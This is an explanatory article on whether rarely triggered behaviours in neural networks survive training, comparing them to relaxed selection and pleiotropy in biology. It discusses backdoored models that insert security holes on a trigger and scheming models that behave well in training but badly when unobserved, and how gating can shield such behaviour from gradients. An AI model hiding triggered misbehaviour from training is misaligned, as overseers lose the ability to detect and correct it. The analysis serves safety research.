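# Shared parameters and the relaxed-selection analogy for rarely triggered behaviours in neural networks

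## The analogy and the objection

The relaxed-selection analogy compares the training of neural networks to biological evolution. Natural selection acts only weakly on a trait that organisms seldom use. Similarly, a behaviour that a neural network shows only on rare inputs might escape the training that shapes the rest of the network. This matters for AI safety because some of the behaviours that most worry researchers would be rare. A model could act well in every situation its developers train it on but badly in one they never included.

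The objection is that a rare behaviour may depend on the same weights that the network uses for everything else, much as one gene can influence several traits. If so, training on ordinary inputs should affect the behaviour indirectly.

### Relaxed selection and pleiotropy

*Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) uses the term relaxed selection for cases where an environmental change weakens or removes a source of selection that used to maintain a trait. More broadly, the term covers any weakening of selection on a trait, including when organisms carry the trait but seldom express it. Genetic differences that don't affect the body or behaviour can accumulate because selection cannot act on them.

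California ground squirrels, for example, evolved alongside rattlesnakes. They recognise snakes and harass them, for instance by throwing sand, and their bodies resist the venom. The Lake Tahoe basin has no predatory snakes, and selection on these defences has been relaxed there for an estimated 70,000 years. The squirrels there have lost nearly all of their resistance to venom, but they still recognise rattlesnakes and throw sand at them. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) reports that anti-snake behaviour has persisted to some degree for 70,000 to 300,000 years across several populations, and that squirrels that face no threat from snakes are wary even of sticks that look like them. The Arctic ground squirrel, however, has been free of snakes for about three million years and shows no sign of recognising them.

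The behaviour may outlast the resistance because a squirrel performs its defence only when it meets a snake or something it mistakes for one. Where there are no snakes, carrying the behaviour takes few or no resources, while a physical trait usually takes resources to build and maintain whether or not the animal uses it. Lahti and colleagues make the same point in general terms: an unexpressed trait escapes direct selection, except for selection against the resources its upkeep requires. Rayner and colleagues also distinguish relaxed selection from reversed selection, in which the trait has become harmful and selection works against it. A trait can last a long time under relaxed selection but disappear quickly under reversed selection.

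The other explanation is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects more than one trait, or one trait in more than one context. In *Culex* mosquitoes, for example, a modified nervous-system enzyme protects the insect from insecticide but does its ordinary job less well. Where nobody sprays, resistance is useless, but selection still acts on the gene because mosquitoes need their nervous systems everywhere. Selection under common conditions therefore affects a trait that matters only under rare ones, and in this case it disfavours resistance.

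Pleiotropy can also protect an unused trait, which persists because it shares its genetic or developmental basis with a trait that is still in use. Lahti and colleagues call this "buttressing pleiotropy". They think it likely for behaviour because many behaviours use the same neural systems for perception and cognition, but they note that nobody had demonstrated it directly in a natural population. It could explain why the squirrels still recognise snakes, if the systems behind that recognition also help them avoid other predators. Wang and DuBose (2025) model this protective effect mathematically in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*.

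### Networks, training and triggers

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. A language model takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. The input passes through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of intermediate numbers, called activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next while the activations change.

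Researchers who study the inside of networks describe them in terms of larger units than single weights. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for some property of the input or output, such as "this text is in French". An attention head is a unit that moves information between positions in the text. One head might carry the subject of a sentence forward to the place where the verb has to agree with it. (Attention heads belong to the transformer, the design behind most current language models.)

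Training sets a network's weights using a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones, averaged over many examples. In pre-training, the first phase, the model learns to predict how a document continues from its beginning, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that follows. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, hence the name stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Later phases use other measures of success, such as ratings of the model's answers, but they also compute a gradient and shift the weights.

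A rarely triggered behaviour is one that a network produces only on inputs that seldom or never occur in the training under discussion. The trigger is the cue in the input that switches the behaviour on, and the common inputs are the training inputs that lack it. Such a behaviour needs a gate, which detects the trigger, and executing components, which produce the behaviour once the gate opens. The gate has to process every input and stay closed when the trigger is absent. While it is closed, the executing components may be inactive or used for other behaviours.

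A backdoor is a triggered behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model through its training data. For example, an attacker might train a model to write sound code normally but insert a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears. Backdoors are dangerous, but they are also convenient for experiments because the researcher knows the trigger.

A scheming model behaves well in training and badly when it judges that it is not being trained. Nobody knows in advance what will trigger the bad behaviour. It might be a date, access to a real company's systems, or an overall impression that the situation is genuine. In an extreme case, the trigger is something the developers could not produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number that nobody knows how to factor, so no choice of training inputs would bring out the bad behaviour.

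### The analogy in steps

The analogy has no single canonical statement. Its parts come from evolutionary biology and from separate discussions of how training selects among possible models. Put together, they give the following argument:

1. Training changes a network only through the loss on the inputs that occur in training.
2. A behaviour whose trigger never occurs in training produces no output there, so it adds nothing to the loss.
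3. If a behaviour adds nothing to the loss, training has no reason to weaken it and no reason to keep it in working order.
4. Training therefore neither removes nor maintains the behaviour, and a harmful one could last through a great deal of further training, as snake recognition lasted in the squirrels.

The first two premises have support in the AI safety literature. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treats a motivation as one kind of "cognitive pattern" that training may select. It estimates how strongly training selects a pattern by working out which actions the pattern would lead to, and then how much those actions would help the pattern gain influence in the deployed model. On this account, selection works through behaviour, so two motivations that lead to the same actions throughout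 training should be equally fit, even if they would lead to different actions afterwards. The essay presents this as a simplified model and acknowledges that its causal diagram leaves out important mechanisms.

*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* makes a similar point by considering the loss. It notes that if training continued until the loss reached zero, it could produce any of several types of model, some of them deceptive. These models would all have the same loss, so something else would have to favour one over another, such as the path that gradient descent takes through the possible settings of the weights.

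The third premise is much weaker, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose that a share *p* of the training inputs contains the trigger. The total loss is then

L = (1 − p) · L_common + p · L_trigger

where L_common is the average loss on the common inputs and L_trigger the average loss on inputs with the trigger. If *p* is zero, the second term vanishes, which is what premise 2 asserts. But L_common is still there, and it depends on the network's weights, possibly including the very weights that produce the triggered behaviour. A behaviour can add nothing to the loss and still change whenever gradient descent changes those weights for some other reason.

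Premise 3 also needs a smaller correction. Many training set-ups include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a weight isn't useful on the common inputs, training does nothing to offset this shrinkage, and the weight gradually approaches zero. Weight decay is the closest equivalent in a network to the burden of maintaining an unused trait.

### How far selection resembles gradient descent

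Whether evidence about squirrels says anything about networks depends on how alike the two processes are. In one idealised case they nearly coincide. Take a parent that produces an exact copy of itself and a mutant, and let selection keep one of them, with better odds for the fitter. The average evolutionary step then points along the gradient of fitness, provided that:

- fitness is a continuous function of the genome and never changes;
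- the genome is a list of continuous numbers of fixed length;
- mutations are equally likely in every direction;
- mutations are vanishingly small;
- the population consists of only this parent and its two offspring;
- organisms do not exchange or recombine genes.

A large population can substitute for the last two conditions if its genes eventually mix throughout, so that each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out. No real population meets all the conditions. Even in the ideal case, the steps match those of ordinary SGD only in average direction, since their size and the pattern of random variation around them can differ.

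The differences matter for traits that go unexpressed. In nature, such traits decay partly because random mutations damage them and selection does not remove the damage. Gradient descent has no population of variants and no random mutations. It works on one network, and apart from weight decay, a weight changes only when a gradient computed on some training input moves it. The change that updates on common inputs cause in a rarely triggered behaviour is called indirect gradient pressure. If the trigger never occurs in training, all training inputs are common inputs, so only indirect gradient pressure and weight decay can change the behaviour.

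Gradient descent also updates all the weights at once, whereas a typical mutation alters one place in the genome. Each update therefore has many more chances to disturb a behaviour it was not computed to change. If a silent behaviour shares its weights with common ones, the biological analogy may understate how easily training can disrupt it.

### Three claims inside the objection

The objection from shared parameters consists of three claims, and each can be true while the next is false.

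The sharing claim is that the weights behind the triggered behaviour are also used on common inputs. Taken literally, this is nearly trivial, because in many networks every input passes through nearly all the weights. The more substantive claim is that the same weights, features and attention heads make a real difference to both behaviours. This should often be true. For example, a model that inserts security holes on cue needs its general knowledge of programming to do it. The gate may be an exception, because a few weights might do little except detect one odd phrase. Researchers can test for sharing by looking inside networks, for instance by switching off components and seeing which behaviours get worse.

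Shared weights do not guarantee the reach claim, which is that training on common inputs changes the triggered behaviour. Suppose the backdoored programming model already writes excellent code when the trigger is absent. Further training on good code would then produce small gradients and hardly move the shared weights. Even if the weights do move, the effects of their changes on the triggered output may cancel out. Testing for reach requires training a model on common inputs and measuring the triggered behaviour before and after.

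The direction claim is that the change goes against the behaviour. The first two claims, if true, refute the idea that training leaves a silent behaviour alone, but they are not reassuring, because the behaviour might get stronger. For example, more practice at programming could make the backdoored model's security holes harder to spot. For a small step, the direction depends on the gradient overlap, which is the inner product of the loss gradients on the two kinds of input. If the loss on triggered inputs counts the triggered behaviour as the correct output, a step on common inputs strengthens the behaviour when the overlap is positive and weakens it when the overlap is negative. Sharing can even protect the behaviour, since training on common inputs maintains useful weights that weight decay would otherwise shrink.

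The objection depends on a case more like the mosquitoes. Suppose the triggered behaviour draws on a general tendency to mislead the user, and this tendency also slightly affects ordinary answers, where it raises the loss. Training would then weaken the tendency, and the triggered behaviour might weaken with it. But gradient descent could also lower the loss by making the gate more exact, so that the tendency no longer affects ordinary answers but keeps its full strength when the trigger is present. Tests on common inputs would show an improvement either way.

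## How pleiotropy affects seldom-expressed traits in biology

Biologists have modelled how quickly a trait decays when few organisms express it, and how much pleiotropy slows the decay. The result depends on what the common conditions favour and on whether the traits continue to share genes.

### Selection on a gene that few organisms express

Many organisms can develop or behave differently in different conditions without any change in their genes. Because of this ability, which biologists call plasticity, an organism may carry genes it never uses. *The Genetic Signature of Conditional Expression* (Van Dyken and Wade, 2010) models a gene that every individual carries and passes on but that only a fraction φ of individuals express. Natural selection acts on the gene only in that fraction, so harmful mutations accumulate and helpful ones spread less easily.

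Suppose a mutation reduces an individual's number of offspring by 1% if the individual expresses the gene, and one individual in a hundred does so. The average reduction across all carriers is then 0.01%. Purifying selection, which removes harmful mutations, is therefore a hundred times weaker than on a gene that everyone expresses. In general, if a fraction φ of carriers express the gene, a reduction of *s* averages out to φ*s*.

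New mutations still arise at the usual rate because every individual copies the gene. In the simplest textbook case, harmful versions arise at a rate *u* per generation and level off at a frequency of about *u*/(φ*s*). If a tenth as many individuals express the gene, the harmful versions become ten times as common.

When φ is small enough, chance affects a mutation's spread more than selection does. Some individuals leave more offspring than others through luck alone, and this matters more in a small population. Selection has little influence on a mutation that reduces its carriers' fitness, on average, by less than roughly one divided by the population size. The mutation in the example falls below that threshold in a population of 1,000 but not in one of a million.

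A gene may be rarely expressed because only a few individuals express it in each generation, or because the whole population expresses it only once in many generations. Van Dyken and Wade find that both patterns weaken selection to about the same degree.

Snell-Rood, Van Dyken and colleagues (2010) argue in their review, *Toward a population genetic framework of developmental evolution*, that a trade-off limits how much plasticity a species can maintain. If a gene is active in only one environment, evolution can adjust it for that environment without causing harm in others. But selection also acts on the gene less often, so it collects more mutations.

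### A model of sharing

Many genes are used in several conditions, but more in some than in others. Wang and DuBose represent this by giving each organism a list of underlying trait values, *z*, which it uses to different extents in different conditions. In their example, an enzyme helps make a yellow pigment. The value *z* is how strongly the enzyme binds to its raw material, but the organism's colour also depends on how much of the enzyme it produces.

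The model has two phenotypes, or sets of observable characteristics. Every individual expresses the ordinary phenotype, P_A, and an individual expresses the conditional phenotype, P_C, with probability f_C. For each underlying trait, a number *r* gives the trait's expression in the conditional phenotype as a share of its total expression in both:

P_C = r · z

P_A = (1 − r) · z

A trait with *r* = 1 contributes only to the conditional phenotype, and one with *r* = 0 only to the ordinary phenotype. A trait with *r* = 0.5 contributes equally to both, which is the highest degree of pleiotropy in the model. Mutations make small random changes to *z*, so a mutation in a shared trait alters both phenotypes.

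Each phenotype has an optimum, and its fitness W falls as it moves away:

W = exp(−σ_s · distance²)

Here σ_s is the strength of selection. An individual's expected total fitness is f_C · W_C + W_A. If nobody expresses the conditional phenotype, f_C is zero and so is the first term, just as triggered inputs add nothing to the training loss when the trigger never occurs. But selection on the ordinary phenotype still acts on the same *z*.

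Wang and DuBose simulated a population of 1,000 asexual organisms with 20 underlying traits. In each generation, the program drew parents at random, with better odds for the fitter ones, and added mutations to their offspring. The conditional phenotype went unexpressed for 50 generations under three arrangements:

- **No pleiotropy:** every trait belonged entirely to one phenotype or the other.
- **Low pleiotropy:** *r* varied widely from trait to trait.
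- **High pleiotropy:** most traits had an *r* close to 0.5.

Without pleiotropy, the fitness of the conditional phenotype fell rapidly. Low pleiotropy slowed the fall significantly, and high pleiotropy slowed it further.

For a single trait, a few equations can replace the simulation. The population starts at the optimum with no variation, and V_t is the variance of *z* after *t* generations:

S = σ_s · [f_C · r² + (1 − r)²] / (1 + f_C)

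V_(t+1) = V_t / (1 + 2 · S · V_t) + σ_m²

S is the combined strength of selection on the trait through both phenotypes. The formula is an approximation that is most accurate when the trait is near its optimum. In the second equation, the first term is the variance that remains after selection has removed some of the individuals far from the optimum. The second term is the variance that new mutations add, and σ_m is the standard deviation of their effects.

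The expected fitness of the conditional phenotype, if the organisms were to express it at that point, is

E[W_C] = 1 / √(1 + 2 · σ_s · r² · V_t)

The decay rate is the average rate at which the logarithm of this fitness falls per generation.

### One trait worked through

Wang and DuBose's simulations use σ_m = 0.1 and σ_s = 1. The figures below are this reference's own calculations, made by putting those values into the equations for a trait that no individual expresses. The paper does not report them.

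With *r* = 1, the trait has no role in the ordinary phenotype, so S is zero. Mutation adds 0.01 to the variance each generation, so the variance reaches 0.5 after 50 generations. Expected conditional fitness is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. With *r* = 0.5, S is 0.25. The variance levels off at just under 0.15, and fitness is still about 0.97. Sharing cuts the decay rate to a tenth, from about 0.007 to about 0.0007 per generation.

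Selection causes only part of that difference. At *r* = 0.5 the trait also contributes half as much to the conditional phenotype, so a given change in *z* does less damage. To separate the two effects, one can keep *r* at 0.5 and set S to zero, which lets mutations accumulate freely.

| Case | Fitness after 50 generations | Fitness after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Unshared trait (*r* = 1) | 0.71 | 0.22 |
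| Shared trait (*r* = 0.5), no selection | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Shared trait (*r* = 0.5), with selection | 0.97 | 0.97 |

After 50 generations, much of the apparent protection comes from the trait's smaller contribution, which alone raises fitness from 0.71 to 0.89. Selection adds another 0.08. The split depends on which effect is calculated first. If selection first reduces the variance, fitness rises from 0.71 to 0.88, and the smaller contribution adds the remaining 0.09. Over 1,000 generations selection matters much more, because without it the variance keeps growing.

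The equations also show why sharing matters most when expression is rarest, one of the paper's main findings. At *r* = 0.5, the terms containing f_C cancel, so S is 0.25 and fitness after 50 generations is 0.97 however often organisms express the conditional phenotype. An unshared trait depends entirely on its own expression, so its fitness after 50 generations is about 0.71 if no individuals express it, 0.83 if a tenth do, and 0.91 if all do.

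Wang and DuBose find a similar pattern when the whole population expresses the trait once every several generations. If the gaps between expression are long, traits with *r* above roughly 0.9 then get little protection, so a small amount of sharing may do very little to preserve a trait.

### When the two contexts favour different values

The protection depends on the assumption that the same value of *z* suits both the ordinary and the conditional phenotype. Wang and DuBose derive both optima from the same underlying trait value, so selection on the ordinary phenotype also keeps *z* at a value that suits the conditional one.

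Suppose instead that the two phenotypes work best at values of *z* 2 units apart, or twenty times the standard deviation of a single mutation. The population starts at the conditional phenotype's optimum, and again no individual expresses that phenotype. With *r* = 0.5, selection moves the average nearly all the way to the ordinary optimum within 50 generations. Extending the same equations to two optima gives a conditional fitness of about 0.42, well below the 0.71 of an unshared trait. With these parameters, sharing makes conditional fitness lower than that of an unshared trait once the optima are more than about 1.2 units apart.

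Cave fish may provide a natural example. Lahti and colleagues report that in the Mexican tetra, stronger signalling by the gene *sonic hedgehog* produces more taste buds but also causes the lens of the eye to degenerate. If taste helps the fish find food in the dark, selection for taste could speed up the loss of their eyes, which would probably take longer through disuse alone.

The objection from shared parameters holds only if there is a conflict of this kind, as there is in the mosquitoes. Biologists usually ask whether a useful trait will survive, whereas AI developers would want a harmful behaviour to disappear, so the protection in Wang and DuBose's model would make their task harder.

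### When sharing itself evolves

Wang and DuBose also ran simulations in which *r* could mutate along with *z*. Conditional fitness fell faster in these simulations than when *r* was fixed.

The direction in which *r* moves depends on the ordinary phenotype:

- If the ordinary phenotype would do better with less of a trait, selection tends to raise *r*, because P_A = (1 − r) · z shrinks as *r* grows.
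- If it needs much more of the trait, *r* tends to fall.
- If the trait is already close to what it needs, *r* settles at an intermediate value and the two phenotypes stay linked.

A rise in *r* harms the conditional phenotype in two ways. It shifts P_C = r · z away from its optimum even if *z* stays the same, and it weakens selection on *z*. When no individual expresses the conditional phenotype, selection on *z* is proportional to (1 − r)², so raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it 25 times weaker. Mutations can then damage the conditional phenotype with little effect on the ordinary one.

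Lahti and colleagues expect something similar for a different reason. If an unused trait reduces fitness, selection favours any mutation that separates it from the useful trait that maintains it. The equivalent in a network would be its gate becoming more exact.

These results show what can happen, but not how fast it happens in nature. Wang and DuBose assumed high mutation rates and fairly strong selection to make the effect of pleiotropy clear. They note that their choice of mutation sizes for *r* implies more knowledge of how mutations change gene expression than biologists have. To their knowledge, nobody has tested the predictions about evolving *r* in real organisms.

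### Evidence from genomes

The more basic prediction, that selection is weaker on genes with more restricted expression, has better support. Roberts and Josephs (2023), in *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression*, tested it in thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a plant geneticists often study. They collected 24,101 sequencing runs from 306 published studies covering more than 200 experimental treatments, including heat, cold and drought. The runs measure how active each gene was in each sample.

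For every gene, they calculated an index of how specific its activity was to particular treatments. The index is 0 for a gene equally active in all treatments and 1 for a gene active in only one. A gene with an activity of 10 in one treatment and 5 in each of three others would score 0.5.

They then looked for signs of selection in the DNA of 1,135 natural lines of the plant and in comparisons with a related species, *Arabidopsis lyrata*. Genes with more treatment-specific activity had more differences that change the resulting protein, both within the species and between the two. Weaker purifying selection fits the data better than rapid adaptation does, because these genes did not show stronger signs of selection for new, useful versions.

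The pattern remained after Roberts and Josephs controlled for the following:

- the gene's overall level of activity;
- its length and chemical composition;
- how specific its activity was to particular tissues;
- technical differences between the studies.

It is still a correlation, and laboratory treatments are only a rough substitute for the conditions that the plant's ancestors met.

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells that gather into a multicellular body when food runs out, and some of its genes are active only in this social phase. These social genes might evolve quickly because selection on them is relaxed, but conflict between cells in the body could have the same effect. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* compares the genomes of 67 strains and finds that social genes vary more and evolve faster, in a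 way that fits relaxed selection better than conflict.

The same study found that non-social genes that were inactive at every point measured in the life cycle, and presumably work only in other conditions, are also more variable. Conflict between cells in a social group can't easily explain variation in non-social genes, so this supports rare expression as the cause in both sets of genes.

Horned beetles of the genus *Onthophagus* show how much two alternative phenotypes can share. A male that eats well as a larva usually grows large, develops horns and fights for mates. A poorly fed male stays small and nearly hornless, and mates by sneaking past the fighters. *Developmental decoupling of alternative phenotypes* (Snell-Rood, Cash and colleagues, 2010) compared gene activity in single tissues taken from the two kinds of male on the first day of the pupal stage. *Epigenetic Mechanisms Underlying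 Developmental Plasticity in Horned Beetles* (Valena and Moczek, 2012) reviews the results.

In any given tissue, the two kinds of male were far more alike than different. Where gene activity did differ, however, the differences were at least as frequent and as large as those between males and females. Snell-Rood and colleagues conclude that the two forms are partly decoupled, with significant consequences for their evolution, but perhaps less decoupled than biologists sometimes assume.

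Warren, Vera and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Development and Evolution of Exaggerated Traits*, combined sequences from two species of horned beetle with earlier data. They found signs of relaxed selection in genes whose activity differed between horned and hornless males. But a small group of genes with higher activity in horns showed recent selection for new versions, as one would expect if larger horns win more mates. Specialisation can therefore lead to decay or to rapid improvement, depending on how strong selection is when the organism uses the gene.

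Relaxed selection may also cause restricted expression. A gene already under weak selection may be freer to change where and when it is active, so it may become specific to one form after its sequence has started to change quickly. The comparisons show that restricted expression and relaxed selection occur together, but not which came first. They also measure changes in genes, which do not necessarily produce equally large changes in the trait.

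### Behaviours that outlast their use

The review of vestigial behaviours by Rayner and colleagues describes traits rather than genes. Besides the California ground squirrels, it includes the following cases:

- **Village weavers** came to islands without cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests. They kept the habit of rejecting foreign eggs from the eighteenth century until another parasitic bird arrived in the 1970s. Meanwhile, their own eggs lost some of the distinctive colouring that makes a foreign egg easy to spot.
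- **Trinidadian guppies** swim in schools as a defence against predators. Researchers moved some to a place with few predators, and after 16 years, or about 50 generations, their schooling appeared unchanged although the males had become brighter.
- **Baltic clams** have lived without predatory crabs in part of their range for several thousand years. They still burrow to escape from crabs about as much as clams that face them.
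- **Santa Catalina rattlesnakes** have only a remnant of a rattle, but they still twitch their tails when people approach.

Pleiotropy could explain this persistence, as it could for the squirrels. The behaviour could also persist because an animal performs it only on cue, so it does little to reduce the animal's fitness. Rayner and colleagues give two further explanations. Behaviour varies a lot with experience and circumstances, which makes selection on the underlying genes less effective. And if a necessary body part disappears first, as with the snakes' rattles, the behaviour no longer has its old effect, so selection against it is weaker.

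The review does not establish how much each explanation contributes, and no one has tested quantitatively whether behaviours last longer than physical traits. The cases are selected examples, and some behaviours disappear quickly even when their cue is rare. Lahti and colleagues cite a population of water fleas that used to avoid light when they smelled fish. After predatory fish became less common, the population lost this response within ten years.

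Biologists can look for pleiotropy more directly by testing whether selection still maintains the genes behind an apparently useless trait. Lahti and colleagues give the example of *Cuscuta*, a parasitic plant whose photosynthesis genes still appear to be under strong purifying selection. Those genes may have another function, which would be pleiotropy, or the plant may still benefit from photosynthesis in a way biologists have overlooked.

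## How training on common inputs changes behaviour on rare ones

A network produces an output for a triggered input even if it never saw one in training. The loss on such inputs, L_trigger, therefore has a value and a gradient throughout training, although nobody computes them. Comparing this gradient with the gradient on common inputs shows how a training step affects a rarely triggered behaviour.

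### The gradient-overlap rule

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights, and let g_common and g_trigger be the gradients of L_common and L_trigger. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. Plain gradient descent on common inputs changes the weights from θ to

θ − η · g_common

If the step is small, each weight changes L_trigger by the distance it moves times its entry in g_trigger. Adding up these effects gives

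change in L_trigger ≈ −η · (g_common · g_trigger)

The part in brackets is the gradient overlap. *Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) derives the same rule for any two examples. Because L_trigger is computed with the triggered behaviour as the correct output, a positive overlap strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. If the overlap is zero, the step has no effect on the behaviour, to a first approximation.

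Suppose a network has only two weights, with g_common = (2, 1) and g_trigger = (1, −3). The overlap is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1, so a training step on common inputs with a learning rate of 0.01 raises L_trigger by about 0.01. The change in the first weight helps the triggered behaviour, but the change in the second harms it more. In a network with billions of weights, many such effects can cancel out.

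The rule is only a first approximation because it ignores curvature, the way gradients change as the weights move. Curvature matters most for a behaviour the network has already learned well. L_trigger is then close to its minimum, so g_trigger and the overlap are almost zero, and one small step does almost no harm. But from there, almost any movement of the weights that affects L_trigger will raise it, and the harm grows with roughly the square of the distance they travel. The overlap at the start of further training can therefore fail to predict later damage.

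### How Adam changes the overlap

Instead of plain gradient descent, developers of large language models usually use Adam or a variant of it, which adjusts the step separately for each weight. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients, *m*, and of their squares, *v*, and moves the weight by about η · m / √v. To predict the effect on L_trigger, one therefore has to replace g_common in the overlap with m / √v.

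Adam's rescaling can reverse the sign of the overlap. Suppose g_common has been steady at (1, 0.01) for many steps, and g_trigger is (1, −2). The overlap before rescaling is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so plain gradient descent would strengthen the behaviour. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, so both weights move by about the same amount. The rescaled overlap is then about 1 − 2 = −1, and the step weakens the behaviour.

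Under Adam, a weight that gets only tiny gradients from common inputs can still move by about the full learning rate at each step, provided those gradients keep the same sign. If the sign changes from one batch to the next, the gradients mostly cancel in Adam's running average, *m*, and the weight moves slowly. A weight whose gradient has always been exactly zero moves only through weight decay.

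### A linear example

The simplest model with shared weights multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, so its output on an input *x* is w · x. Let *c* be a common input and *r* a rare one, both vectors of length 1, with an overlap of s = c · r = 0.3. The output on *c* starts 1 below its target, so the error *e* is 1. The loss is half the squared error.

The gradient of this loss is −e · c, so each step adds η · e · c to the weights. The common output rises by η · e, and the rare output rises by η · e · s. With a learning rate of 0.1, training proceeds as follows:

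| Steps | Remaining error on the common input | Total shift in the rare output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.195 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.298 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.300 |

The rare output shifts by a total of 0.3, which is the overlap times the initial error, and then stops changing however long training continues. A different learning rate would change how quickly the output shifts, but not by how much.

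If the common output had started 1 above its target, the rare output would have fallen by 0.3. If a rare output of 1 corresponded to a harmful behaviour, that output would have dropped to 0.7, and most of the behaviour would have remained.

The shift stops because most of the rare input lies along a direction in which training never changes the weights. The rare input *r* equals 0.3 · c + 0.954 · u, where *u* is a vector of length 1 at right angles to *c*. Every update is a multiple of *c*, so w · u keeps its original value.

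The same reasoning applies to any number of common inputs. Each update is a combination of common input vectors, so the total change in the weights lies in their span, the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them. Training affects the rare output only through the part of *r* inside that span. More varied common inputs give a larger span. If they span the whole input space and the model fits them all exactly, they determine the weights completely, and therefore the rare output as well.

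In practice, training may be too slow to correct errors in every direction in the span of the common inputs. Suppose the square of these inputs' component in some direction averages one millionth. With a learning rate of 0.1, halving the error in that direction takes about seven million steps.

Two inputs can also use all the same weights without training on one changing the output on the other. Take a model with two weights, and let *c* be proportional to (1, 1) and *r* to (1, −1). Training on *c* raises or lowers both weights by the same amount, and the two changes cancel exactly in the output on *r*. Switching off either weight would generally change both outputs, so that test would find complete sharing even though training on *c* has no effect on *r*. Training on one input affects the output on the other only if the two share a direction in the space of weights.

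The linear model carries over to a deep network if each input vector is replaced by the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. This gradient is the input itself in the linear model, but in a deep network it changes as the weights change, so training on common inputs may later move the weights in directions that it cannot move them now. Adam can also move the weights outside the span of the common inputs' gradients, because it rescales each weight's update separately. For large networks, then, the assumption that common inputs leave part of the weight space unchanged is an approximation that works best over short stretches of training.

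### After the network has fitted the common inputs

As the error on the common inputs shrinks, the gradient shrinks too, and the indirect gradient pressure fades. A language model's loss never reaches zero because no model can predict text perfectly. Individual batches still produce gradients, but these largely cancel out on average, so the weights fluctuate instead of moving steadily in one direction.

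The curvature of the common loss now keeps the weights in place along the shared directions. If the linear model's weights move a small distance δ along *c*, the common loss rises by δ²/2 and the next few training steps undo the move. A move along *u* doesn't change the common loss, so training on common inputs doesn't reverse it. Training holds the shared part of a rare behaviour at whatever value suits the common inputs, much as selection on the ordinary phenotype does in Wang and DuBose's model.

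More of the same training therefore puts little pressure on the behaviour. To add pressure, developers have to create new errors, for example by adding different kinds of common input or changing which answers count as correct. Fine-tuning, which trains a pre-trained model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, creates such errors.

The size of the network also matters. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, study a simplified network that learns a mixture of regression tasks, some far more frequent than others. The tasks share an encoder that can hold only a fixed number of features, called its width. The combined gradient from the common tasks satisfies

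size of gradient ≤ 2 · √(λ · δ_F)

where δ_F is the part of the common tasks that the encoder hasn't yet captured, weighted by frequency, and λ measures the strength of their most important feature. A wider encoder can make δ_F smaller, so the common tasks disturb everything else less.

The utility of each feature in the model is the frequency of its task times the feature's importance for that task. The best encoder of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility. If a rare feature falls below the cut-off, the network may learn it briefly when the task appears, but updates on common tasks then overwrite it.

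Huang and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of 32 tasks, repeatedly withholding the rare task for a fixed number of steps (1,280 in one case) and then bringing it back. Narrow networks learned some of the task each time it appeared but lost it before the next appearance, while wide networks kept more of what they had learned and improved on it.

A behaviour whose trigger never occurs has a frequency of zero, so its utility in this model is zero. If the common tasks need the capacity its features use, those features are among the first the network loses. If there is spare capacity, updates on common tasks may leave those features unchanged, and larger networks have more capacity. However, Huang and colleagues were studying useful rare tasks. Their model also gives different tasks entirely separate features, so it cannot show what happens when a rare behaviour shares features with common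 ones.

### How gates block gradients

Some parts of a network switch off on certain inputs. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. When the sum is negative, a tiny change in the neuron's incoming weights doesn't affect its output, so their gradient is zero. The outgoing weights multiply that zero output, so their gradient is also zero. If the neuron stays inactive on every common input, training on those inputs cannot change its weights except through weight decay.

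Larger blocks can switch off in the same way. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each piece of text. An expert that the router doesn't pick doesn't affect the output and receives no gradient. This would completely isolate a triggered behaviour only if common inputs never used its expert. Many developers add a term to the loss that penalises uneven use of the experts, which makes it less likely that only rare inputs use a given expert.

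Many current models use smooth alternatives to ReLU that never switch off fully. With GELU, for example, a neuron whose inputs add up to −3 still passes back about 1% as much gradient as a strongly active one. At −5, it passes back less than 0.001%. Adam may amplify these small gradients if they are consistent.

Training on common inputs can correct a ReLU gate that opens when it shouldn't, but not one that fails to open on its rare trigger. The gate's inputs come from earlier layers, whose weights keep changing, so it may begin to open on some common inputs. If the behaviour then raises the loss, the gate's weights receive a gradient that tends to close it again. The same changes in earlier layers could also leave the gate unable to open on the trigger, but training doesn't repair this failure because it causes no error on common inputs.

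### How fast weight decay works

Weight decay shrinks every weight, including those that receive no gradient. In its usual form, it multiplies each weight at every step by 1 minus the learning rate times a decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step removes one part in 100,000. A weight that nothing else changes halves in about 69,300 steps (ln 2 / 0.00001).

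The behaviour may fade faster than any single weight. When a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have all halved, its contribution to the output falls to about a quarter. But a weakened signal may still be enough to produce the behaviour, and later layers that rescale their inputs can make up for some of the loss.

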